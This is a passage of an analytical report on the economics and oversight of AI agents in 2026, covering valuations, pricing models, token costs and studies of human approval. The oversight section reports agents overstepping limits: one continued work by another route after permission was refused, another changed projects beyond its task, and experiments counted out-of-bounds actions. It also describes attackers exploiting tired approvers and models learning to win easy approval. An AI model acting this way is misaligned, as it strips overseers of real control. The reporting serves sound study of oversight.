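| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026 | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About $80 billion | 19 |

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November because its revenue grew even faster. The last column fell, so investors did not become more optimistic about each dollar of sales. They still valued the company at about 19 times its annualized revenue, even though it made an operating loss in its latest quarter. That price makes sense only if sales and profits grow a great deal.

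Opinions on that forecast varied widely within a few weeks. In late October, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. Anthropic then proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and sold at $83. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. These differences do not reflect any change in how businesses used agents during those weeks.

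A company's valuation also reflects much more than agents. Anthropic spends investors' money on training models that people use both to draft work and to complete whole tasks. Investors may be betting on agents, on chat, or on AI that speeds up AI research. Valuations are therefore evidence of what investors expect, and only indirect evidence of what work firms have delegated to AI.

Investment could distort the sales figures if it let companies sell agents below cost, because a business might buy an agent at a subsidised price but drop it at full price. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Investors were in effect covering about half of its costs, though those costs include research as well as serving customers.

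Anthropic is a better test because it has spent little of its investors' money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still held $131 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times what it spent on computing, including for research. Overall, its customers seem to be paying roughly what the service costs, although some heavy users may cost more than they pay.

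### Data centres and borrowed money

Much of the investment goes into data centres. In its first filing, Anthropic listed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully calculated that it would owe 70% of this whether or not it used the capacity. The amended filing gave a broader total of about $895.4 billion, which includes agreements signed after September.

The payments run to 2045. Sacra puts $69.8 billion of them in the twelve months from October 2026 and about $447.5 billion, including that first year, before 2031. From the end of the first year through 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year, which is well above Anthropic's current revenue run-rate and excludes staff costs.

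At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had not yet earned, about 1.5% of what it had agreed to spend. Most customers pay for what they use and can stop. The data-centre contracts are a bet that firms will delegate much more work, so they aren't evidence that firms already have.

Some of the deals are circular. Google invests in Anthropic, resells its models and competes with it, and Anthropic has committed to renting about $121.3 billion of computing from Google. If Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent it on Google's computers, investment and Google's cloud sales would each rise by $10 billion, even if no one bought an agent. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft total at least $269 billion.

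Such deals inflate investment totals and suppliers' sales more than they inflate Anthropic's own revenue, most of which comes from outside customers. But investors' money can also add to that revenue indirectly. A start-up that raises $10 million and spends half of it on Claude adds $5 million to Anthropic's sales, even if the start-up never finds a paying customer.

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that debt raised for AI was increasing the risks to the global financial system. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It also thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits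 investors expect.

A fall in lending could slow conversion even if agents kept improving. Cloud companies would build fewer data centres, computing would cost more, and a shop might have employees handle refunds again because the agent had become too expensive. The sales figures would look much the same if the shop had dropped the agent for making too many mistakes.

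## How agents are priced and what they cost to run

How a company charges for software suggests who it expects to do the work. Under seat pricing, customers pay for each person with access, which suits software that helps people work. Under usage pricing, they pay for computing or actions, however many people are involved. Under outcome pricing, they pay for each finished result, such as a customer-service question that an agent has settled. A company that sells by the seat loses revenue if agents replace its customers' staff, so a switch away from seats suggests that it expects this to happen.

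The price also determines who pays for failed attempts.

| Pricing | If the agent fails | If the agent runs for hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seat | The buyer has already paid | The seller pays for the extra computing |
| Usage | The buyer pays for the attempt | The buyer pays |
| Outcome | The buyer pays nothing | The seller pays |

Suppose each attempt at a refund request costs the seller 30 cents in computing. If the agent settles six requests in ten, the seller spends 50 cents per settled request and can profit at a price of 99 cents. If it settles three in ten, the seller spends $1 and loses money. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the software company Salesforce, points out that outcome pricing is viable only with cheap computing and a high success rate. Because the seller loses money if the agent fails too often, offering this pricing is better evidence than an advertisement that the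 agent usually finishes. But the seller risks only the cost of the attempts. If the agent refunds $200 to the wrong customer, the shop loses the $200 under all three kinds of price.

Most software buyers still don't use outcome pricing. Futurum Group's *Salesforce’s Agentforce Help Agent Bets on Pay-Per-Resolution, Will Enterprises Trust the Model?* reports that 18.7% of 830 buyers used it in the first half of 2026. Credits, usually prepaid units of usage, have spread quickly. In an index of 500 companies cited by SaaStr, a site about the software business, the number selling credits rose from 35 to 79 in a year.

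### Fin: from solved problems to planned handovers

Intercom launched Fin in 2023 and charged 99 cents for each conversation the agent resolved, according to Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*. Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, said charging per seat was not viable because a customer with 1,000 service employees might eventually need only 200, so Intercom would have earned less as Fin did more. Intercom also considered charging for every conversation, but in 2023 customers hesitated to pay for something that might not work.

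Customers liked paying for results but found the bills hard to predict, because they didn't know how many questions would arrive or how many Fin would resolve. Intercom began selling a year's worth of resolutions in advance, which customers could use in any month. It also let customers move spending from seats to resolutions, because some found within a couple of months that they needed fewer people and more of Fin than they had planned. This is unusually direct evidence of spending moving from seats to an agent, though it comes from the seller, and O'Reilly did not say how many customers made the change.

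Customers often set up Intercom's agent, Fin, to collect information, change records and then pass the case to an employee for confirmation. Intercom earned nothing from these cases until 12 March 2026, when it began charging 99 cents for each. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) gives subscription changes, transaction disputes and billing problems as examples, and says that full automation "isn't always appropriate".

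The change suggests that enough customers were keeping a person in the loop for Intercom to want payment for it. Intercom used to earn more if a customer dropped the human step, but now it earns 99 cents either way. The lamp shop has slightly more incentive than before to drop the step, because a planned handover of a large refund now incurs a fee as well as taking up an employee's time.

A resolution also doesn't necessarily mean that the customer's problem was solved. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Fin counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. A customer who gives up without saying so therefore costs the shop 99 cents, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Fin's average resolution rate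 rose from 67% in March to 76% in September, but these rates include customers who left without asking for more help.

By September 2026, the company was using all three kinds of price. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent* lists these terms:

- Fin, the agent that answers customers, costs 99 cents per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month.
- Copilot, an assistant that advises service employees, costs $35 per user per month.
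- Operator, an agent that analyses and improves a firm's customer service, runs on credits, and extra credits cost one cent each.

The tool is priced per seat, but the agents are not. Operator is probably priced by usage because success is hard to define for an open-ended job such as analysing last month's complaints. Prices for outcomes also depend on the value of the result. Fin charges $9.99 for identifying a promising sales prospect, about ten times the price of answering a question, although the computing may cost about the same.

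### Agentforce: from conversations to actions, seats and resolutions

Salesforce, which mainly sells software for managing customer records, at first charged $2 per conversation for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. In May 2025, it introduced a price of $0.10 per action, such as updating a record (Salesforce, 2025). At that price, a conversation with 20 actions costs $2, so simple jobs became far cheaper.

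Salesforce then said it would offer seats (monthly per-user licences with unmetered use) because customers with many users found it hard to plan their usage and feared buying too many credits. In December 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said customers were pushing for more flexibility than a price per conversation gave them, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm*. Devlin (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Starts the AI Pricing Conversation Enterprises Can’t Ignore*, notes that the new seats came with credits, caps and "fair use" terms, so they were not a complete return to the old model.

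The main reason for this move back towards seats was to make bills predictable, not to keep people in charge. It is therefore weaker evidence against conversion than it seems, even though a price per person makes little sense if agents replace people. The licences in Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, which start at $125 per user per month for unmetered use, cover agents that employees use. For agents that deal directly with customers, Salesforce still offers prices per conversation, action or resolution.

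A flat fee can encourage firms to delegate more, because each additional task adds no charge. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes a larger Salesforce contract that gives customers unlimited use of Agentforce for a fixed fee over two or three years. Salesforce was willing to lose money on some of these deals, so demand at that price may overstate what firms would pay in the long run.

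Salesforce also thought its agents could justify prices three to four times as high, which could address O'Reilly's worry about shrinking teams. At four times the price, Salesforce would earn the same from a customer that had cut three-quarters of its seats. Per-seat pricing can therefore still work after agents replace many employees, if each remaining employee directs more agents.

In July 2026, Salesforce added outcome-based pricing of $2 per resolution for Help Agent, a ready-made customer-service agent. A company using the agent pays nothing for a conversation if the customer asks for a human or gives negative feedback. In *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*, Constellation Research sees such pricing as a response to worries about token costs, and expects disputes over what counts as an outcome and who audits it.

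These prices differ greatly. In one of Salesforce's examples, customers ask 20 times a day, or 600 times a month, where their order is. Each time, the agent takes two actions, confirming who the customer is and retrieving the order.

| Price | Monthly bill for 600 questions |
| --- | --- |
| $2 per conversation | $1,200 |
| $0.10 per action | $120 |
| $2 per resolution, if the agent resolves 70% | $840 |

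The 70% rate is Salesforce's reported figure for 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. A shop on the per-action price would spend only 29 cents per resolved question, including the cost of failed attempts. Part of the extra $720 for Help Agent pays for its ready-made set-up and unmetered data use, and part is in effect insurance against paying for failed attempts, which is expensive for simple questions.

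Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion in September 2026. Salesforce now sells resolutions at both 99 cents and $2, so its prices are weaker evidence of what competing companies would charge.

### Copilot: a flat fee for suggestions and a meter for agents

GitHub Copilot moved from a flat fee towards metered use. Until June 2026, most plans came with a monthly allowance of "premium requests". A quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub (2026) decided that it could no longer cover the extra cost of the longer sessions. In the weeks before the change, GitHub paused new sign-ups for several plans, and Neowin's *It's official* links the pause to rapid growth in usage.

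The plans still cost the same, such as $10 a month for an individual and $19 a month per user for a business. They now include credits worth the same amount, which users spend based on token use. A company with 100 business users shares $1,900 of credits a month. If ten engineers use $150 each, $400 remains for the other 90. When the credits run out, the company can pay for more or stop.

GitHub still includes Copilot's original function, suggesting the next lines of code, in the flat fee and charges no credits for it. A programmer can read only so many suggestions in a day, which limits what each person costs GitHub. An agent can keep working while its user is away, and one user can start several, so the amount of computing no longer depends on how fast a person works. This makes the number of users a poor basis for pricing agents.

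Of the three price histories, GitHub's gives the clearest sign of a move from tools to agents. GitHub changed its prices because agentic use was "becoming the default" and cost it much more to serve. But it charges the same rate for usage whether the programmer approves every step or none, so its prices, like revenue, don't show how autonomously the agents work.

### Why agents use so many tokens

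A language model does not remember earlier steps by itself. Each time an agent takes a step, its software sends the model the instructions again, along with the files it has read and the results so far. The agent therefore rereads a growing pile of text. If the first step requires *C* tokens and each later step adds *d* tokens to the pile, the total that the model reads over *n* steps is

*nC* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

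Suppose the lamp shop's programmer asks about a bug in the returns page. The question and the relevant code take up 5,000 tokens, and each step of an agent's work adds 1,000. Sellers often charge less for text the model has recently processed, so the last column shows the cost if that text is charged at a tenth of the normal price.

| Steps | Tokens read | Cost compared with one question | Cost with cheap rereading |
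| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a chat answer) | 5,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 95,000 | 19 times | 4.4 times |
| 40 | 980,000 | 196 times | 28 times |

These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of the text the model writes. Retries raise the cost further. An agent that succeeds half the time and starts again after each failure needs two attempts on average, which doubles the cost.

By the same arithmetic, a better model can be cheaper to use even if each token costs more. If it fixes the bug in 20 steps instead of 40, it reads 290,000 tokens, about 70% fewer. But in the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, Michael Chui comments that the number of tokens used has so far risen faster than the cost per token has fallen.

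### What 10,000 support requests cost

In customer service, the price of the agent matters much less than the wages it saves. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests a month and pays employees $6 to handle each one, or $60,000 in all. If an agent resolves 60% of them at about $1 each, it costs about $6,000 and employees handle the other 4,000 for $24,000, so the total falls to about $30,000.

The shop saves $5 on each request the agent resolves. Extra mistakes cancel the whole saving when

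share of resolutions that are wrong × loss per mistake = $5

If 2% of the agent's 6,000 resolutions are wrong, each of the 120 mistakes would have to cost the shop $250 to cancel out the saving. If a wrong refund loses the item's full price, the saving would disappear once the agent got one refund in eight wrong on $40 lamps, or one in 400 on $2,000 sofas. If a mistake only makes the customer write in again, and the agent's seller cancels its fee, the shop pays the $6 it would have paid anyway.

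Human approval can also cancel the saving. At $5 per check, as in the earlier break-even rule, checking all 6,000 resolutions would cost $30,000, the same amount the shop had saved. Checking a fifth of them would cost $6,000 and leave $24,000 of the saving. A shop that buys an agent to save money therefore has a strong reason not to have a person check everything it does.

The example overstates the saving in one respect, because agents tend to resolve the easier requests, which employees would also have handled quickly. If the easy ones cost $4 for employees to handle and the hard ones $9, the average is still $6, but the monthly saving falls from $30,000 to $18,000. Mistakes would then cancel the saving if they cost an average of $3 per resolution, instead of $5. The $6 may be too low, since Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* puts human handling at roughly $10 to $15. At $10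 for every request, the monthly saving would be $54,000. The shop saves nothing unless it reduces paid hours or finds other useful work for its staff.

A more reliable agent would help the shop more than a cheaper one. Raising the agent's resolution rate from 60% to 76% would save another $8,000 a month, compared with $2,400 from cutting its price by 40%.

### The bills of 2026

Programmers' bills for using agents, by contrast, can be comparable to wages. Early in 2026, some technology companies treated heavy use as a sign of a good employee, a fashion known as "tokenmaxxing". *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks an engineer paid $500,000 should be using $250,000 worth of tokens. O'Brien found that by July companies were looking for cheaper AI because costs had risen without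 a similar rise in productivity.

The cutbacks began with the heaviest users. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, and that Amazon and Meta dropped leaderboards that ranked staff by AI use. In October, Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026).

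These limits still allow a lot of use. At $200 a day, an Apple engineer could spend about $4,200 in a month of 21 working days. Uber's cap is close to what Anthropic's heaviest business users of Claude Code spend, so it would affect few people at an ordinary company. Some of the lost usage was probably worthless too. If an engineer leaves agents running overnight to climb a leaderboard, the company can stop paying for them without losing any real work.

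Firms can also spend less on AI without delegating less work to it. Blake reports that AT&T cut the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending queries to cheaper models where possible. AT&T aims to raise the share handled by open models from 40% to between 60% and 70%. This shift takes business from the makers of the most expensive models.

Across industries, one organisation in five limits its use of AI because of running costs, according to the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues. The share was 25% in technology and 24% in finance, but only 12% in consumer goods and retail. About one respondent in ten reported a limit on chatbots, and the shares for agents and coding agents were similar. Since about twice as many organisations are scaling chatbots as agents, cost probably limits agents more often among the firms that use them widely.

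Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and describe its value as significant. This group was about three times as likely as others to report cost limits on coding agents, though it had only 92 members, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The result fits the idea that firms reach cost limits because they find many uses for agents. Among all respondents, 60% expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

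Other figures are less alarming than they sound. McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* reports that 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets, but a firm can overspend on something it is happy to buy. Poor tracking may explain some of the overspending, since KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that only 26% of organisations could see the cost of running AI at scale in real time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeats a consultant's story that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, but the story is second-hand and the client is unnamed, so it is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

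The same Axios article cites better evidence of disappointment, a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain. In it, 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Savings that small may not cover a large token bill, although the survey was about AI in general, not only agents.

### Where cost slows agents and where it speeds them up

The cost of a given task is falling quickly. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Rijo, customers' cost per task is about 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Claude Opus 5. This is the seller's own estimate, and savings will vary with the work. At that rate, $200 buys as much work as $333 did before, so an Apple engineer who switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could get more done under the new $200 daily limit than under the old $300 one.

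Total spending can rise even when the cost per task falls. If that cost falls by 40%, a firm's bill still grows if it gives agents more than 67% more tasks. A finance department that watches only the total could cap spending just as agents become better value.

For now, low cost is speeding up the shift to agents in customer service. An agent that does $6 worth of work for $1 is attractive as long as its mistakes cost little, and under outcome pricing the business doesn't pay for failed attempts. Further cuts in token prices would make little difference in customer service.

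In programming, cost slows the heaviest use of agents, but most delegation is still worthwhile. If an engineer's time costs a company $100 an hour, spending $200 a day on computing pays for itself by saving two hours a day. Companies are most likely to cut long, speculative jobs, such as having several agents search overnight for improvements nobody asked for.

Cost limits the use of agents more when the work is high-volume and low-value. If the shop wanted an agent to check 10,000 parcels every night at 10 cents each, it would pay $1,000 a night, which is probably more than the checks are worth. Cheaper computing could make this kind of job common, but it would be new work rather than a conversion.

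The cost of computing hardly matters for a mortgage decision or a legal contract. If an agent drafts a contract for $5 and a lawyer charges $300 for an hour of review, making the agent free would lower the total by less than 2%. Saving much more would require shortening or skipping the review.

Cheaper computing therefore adds to the pressure on human approval that Gwern predicted. A cap on tokens may make a firm run fewer agents, but it gives the firm no reason to watch the remaining ones more closely.

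## Where firms keep a person in the loop

Several groups of researchers have interviewed the people who build and supervise agents to find out why firms keep a person in the loop. These interviews give far more detail than a survey of managers can.

### What builders said in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20 interviews and an online survey, conducted between April and November 2025. Each interview covered one system with real users, 14 of them in full production and six in late trials. The survey drew 306 responses from people who build agents, and the researchers kept the 86 that described a system in production or on trial.

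| What builders reported | Share | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 |
| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 |
| Another AI model evaluates it | 52% | 31 |
| The agent mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |

Every question was optional, so far fewer than 86 people answered some of them. Only 31 answered the question about human evaluation, so the true figure among similar builders could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

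Each of these figures is compatible with much less supervision than it suggests. A refund agent that finds the order, checks the return window, asks for a photo, sends the money and emails the customer has taken five steps, so a ten-step limit would let it finish the job. "Human evaluation" includes checks made during development, so a team might have experts mark 500 sample answers before launch and then let the agent run unchecked. A customer who asks a shop's agent for a refund is a human user but doesn't supervise the agent. Human users are a better sign of oversight when they work for the firm, as they do for 52% of the surveyed agents.

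In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the builders had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up capability for control. Builders named reliability as their biggest problem, yet their agents had reached real users because teams had restricted what an unreliable agent could do.

One of the agents helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. It completes each stage by itself but cannot choose a different sequence. A second model scores each response for confidence, and experts see the low-scoring ones along with a random sample of the rest. The team can't rely on quick automatic tests because a mistake may become apparent only later, as a financial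 loss or a delay for the patient.

Another agent diagnoses faults in live computer systems. It can read data but change nothing, so it writes a bug report and engineers take over. This is level 1 on the refund scale, because the agent can search the system without supervision but its output is only advice. Six of the 20 teams restricted their agents to reading data, so some "agents in production" are still tools in the sense that people take the final action. This restriction can delay repairs. If the lamp shop's returns page fails at 3 a.m., a read-only agent can find the cause within minutes, but the page stays broken until an engineer is awake to fix it.

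Only one team let its agent explore freely. That agent updates old code to run on a newer version of Spark, a data-processing program. It works in a copy of the real system, and its code goes into use only after passing automated checks.

### Whether better models would remove the person

Speed mattered little to most of these teams, although Gwern expects firms to remove people because people are slow. Of the 53 builders who answered a question about response times, 66% could accept minutes or longer. Interviewed teams said an agent that took several minutes was still ten times faster than a person. If a task used to take days, a nurse's review adds little delay by comparison. Wages still push firms to remove people, since 72% of builders gave saving staff hours as a reason for using an agent.

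Rules were also a minor concern. Asked to rank their challenges, 38% of 29 builders put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for governance. If firms keep people in the loop mainly because agents fail, better models should let them keep fewer. Pan and colleagues, however, expect human involvement to continue by design even as models improve. They also found that a new model doesn't automatically lead to more autonomy. Some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke a system they had carefully tuned.

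Data from a single period cannot settle this disagreement. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems, the agents took more steps before a person intervened. The researchers think teams tighten control when they deploy an agent, but simple, closely supervised agents may also be more likely to reach production.

The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and at events for agent builders, and they looked for successful deployments, so the sample probably misses companies that gave an agent too much freedom and then withdrew it. Many interviewed teams used Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which are well behind the models of December 2026. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as evidence of how builders think, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

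Managers were cautious about agents in mid-2025. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or work outside the core business (Fortune, 2025). The survey's sponsors, Workato and Amazon Web Services, sell agent products, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust.

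More recent examples look similar. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes DBS Bank, where chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos and people are responsible for the final analysis. At the power company Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations of the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. Both fit Demirer and colleagues' model, in which a long chain of automated steps needs only one check at the end. Lorica warns that most such accounts come from sellers or the companies themselves.

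### Two polls, one month apart

The technology news site VentureBeat asked organisations whether they let agents change production systems (the software that customers and staff use) without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share allowing this fell sharply between July and August 2026.

| Organisations that deploy autonomous agents | July | August |
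| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow some unreviewed production changes, or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

The 56% combines the 32% of organisations that already allowed such changes with the 24% that were working towards allowing them. It also includes organisations that allow only specific low-risk changes, so a shop that lets an agent correct spelling mistakes on its website would count even if a person approved everything else.

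The August poll had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. If July's poll was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a 19-point fall. The bigger problem is that VentureBeat polled two separate groups of volunteers instead of asking the same organisations twice.

A change in respondents' seniority doesn't explain why fewer were willing to allow unreviewed changes in August than in July. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. They were more willing than other respondents to allow unreviewed changes in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers alone, the share willing to allow such changes fell from 88% to 61%.

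Other answers suggest that the two groups differed in ways that job titles don't capture. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, a fast change for one month. The share expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability barely changed, from 31% to 30%. If many organisations had just decided to keep their reviewers, more of them might have planned to spend on review.

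The July share may also have been unusually high. In a June VentureBeat poll, the share was about two-thirds, according to Machine Learning Times. The fall from June is about 11 points, though the two polls may not have calculated the share the same way.

One month's change is therefore weak evidence that firms are becoming more cautious. The August answers are more useful as a snapshot. A third of these agent users already let some changes through unreviewed, and a larger group had no plans to do so. One reason for caution is that 61% of organisations that test their AI before release had, within the past year, seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers.

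Firms sometimes drop human review even when they don't fully trust automated evaluation. In the June poll, only one respondent in twenty fully trusted it, yet most were relying on it for some changes or planning to. This is reasonable for minor changes, such as spelling corrections, which don't need a perfect test.

### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft. The developers supervised agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result.

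Developers rarely watched agents work. They divided jobs into small pieces, which left less to watch and made each result easier to review. Some reviewed very thoroughly. One developer read and approved every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations whose design didn't matter. Reviewing could take longer than expected, because after an agent fixed one mistake, developers felt they had to reread the code in case it had changed something else.

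Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners respond when an agent asks for permission. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Response to an agent's request | Share |
| --- | --- |
| More willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
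| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less willing to let it delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% |

The practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action and whether it suited the task. One preferred to do deletions personally after an agent once requested permission to delete a computer's main drive.

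Granting or refusing permission gave people only partial control over their agents. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the work in a different way. That person could not tell whether the new method complied with the earlier refusals. A firm may therefore have a person approving requests and still get results that nobody approved.

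These answers probably overstate how careful and well informed people are. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all.

### Which actions still need approval

Makers of agent products also require human approval for certain actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found approval requests in 15 of 21 commercial systems. OpenAI's Operator asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and requires them to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Operator refuses some high-risk tasks.

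People outside the software business seem to want similar limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

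Across these studies, approval tends to survive at the point where an agent's work affects somebody else or becomes hard to undo.

| Work | Common arrangement | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading and searching | The agent works alone | The fault-finding agent in the study by Pan and colleagues |
| Drafting and analysis | The agent works alone, and a person uses the result | Credit memos at DBS Bank |
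| Testing code | The agent works alone in a copy of the system | The code-conversion agent |
| Putting changes into production | A person often approves | 42% of agent users in VentureBeat's August poll expected to keep approval |
| Payments and messages | The agent asks first | Operator, and most rules in Yan's experiment |
| Clinical work | A professional makes the final decision | The insurance agent that assists nurses |

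The break-even rule for checks predicts much of this, since a bad draft takes a minute of an employee's time, while a reply or refund that has gone out takes much more to correct. The pattern supports the forecast that work will shift to autonomous agents sooner where errors are easy to correct.

Customer messages fit the pattern least well, since Fin resolves most of its conversations without an employee approving each answer. Firms still require approval mainly for messages that commit them to something, such as replies about transaction disputes and billing problems. Reading has exceptions too, because an agent can do harm just by seeing a password or a medical record.

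There is little evidence on legal sign-off. None of the 20 case studies came from a law firm. The closest was an agent for materials safety and regulatory analysis. It was one of several agents whose teams often had a person verify the result because the tasks were complex.

### Whether the approval is real

Having a person approve an agent's work may be a deliberate safeguard, or it may be a formality that means less as requests pile up.

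The argument that human review is a safeguard rests on how selectively people use it. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners don't treat all requests alike, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had also limited what their agents could do to keep control, which would make little sense if they saw human review as a ritual. Sending experts only the doubtful insurance cases, plus a random sample, is a sensible way to use their limited attention.

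Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than a person can read, and most of its requests are harmless, so the person stops looking closely. The person also gets less practice at the work the agent now does, and becomes worse at spotting mistakes in it. If developers train models on users' approvals, the models may learn to produce plans that people approve easily, whether or not the plans are good.

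Part of this argument dates back to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which better automation leaves its operators less prepared for the rare moments when they must step in. The evidence that this applies to AI agents is still patchy. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on fading skills concerns chatbots or relies on people's own reports, and the argument's final step, about training, is a warning about what could happen.

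They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a long plan, which takes much more concentration to follow.

Developers describe taking shortcuts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Samir Passi co-wrote both that study and the paper with Mitchell, so the two are not fully independent.

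A high approval rate does not by itself show that human review is a formality. Salerno and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. But if 93% of requests are harmless, someone who judged every request correctly would also approve 93%. To assess whether review is an effective safeguard, researchers need to know how often people approve harmful requests.

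Yan's experiment comes closer to measuring this. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who approved actions one at a time let through 96 of 238 such actions (40.3%) and blocked about 60%, which is not far below the 70% catch rate in the earlier example of a $5 check. With a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the check pays for itself when an error costs more than about $417, compared with $357 at 70%.

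On this evidence, human approval misses many out-of-bounds actions but is much better than no check. Real approvers may do worse, because people find it harder to stay alert for rare events. More than a third of the actions in the experiment were out of bounds, whereas a shop's agent might make two mistakes in a hundred. But the participants had no real money or data at stake, and they may have liked some of the extra actions.

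Fatigue from too many requests can't explain all the misses. The group with standing rules saw fewer requests than the group that had to approve every action, an average of 10.9 versus 18, yet blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People in the standing-rules group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Perhaps they assumed their rules had already filtered out the worst requests, but the experiment did not test this.

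Companies that make agents increasingly think routine approvals don't work well. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity and Anthropic told US officials that people who see too many requests begin approving them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that people should be sent only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Attackers could also exploit tired approvers, for example by flooding them with requests or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless summary.

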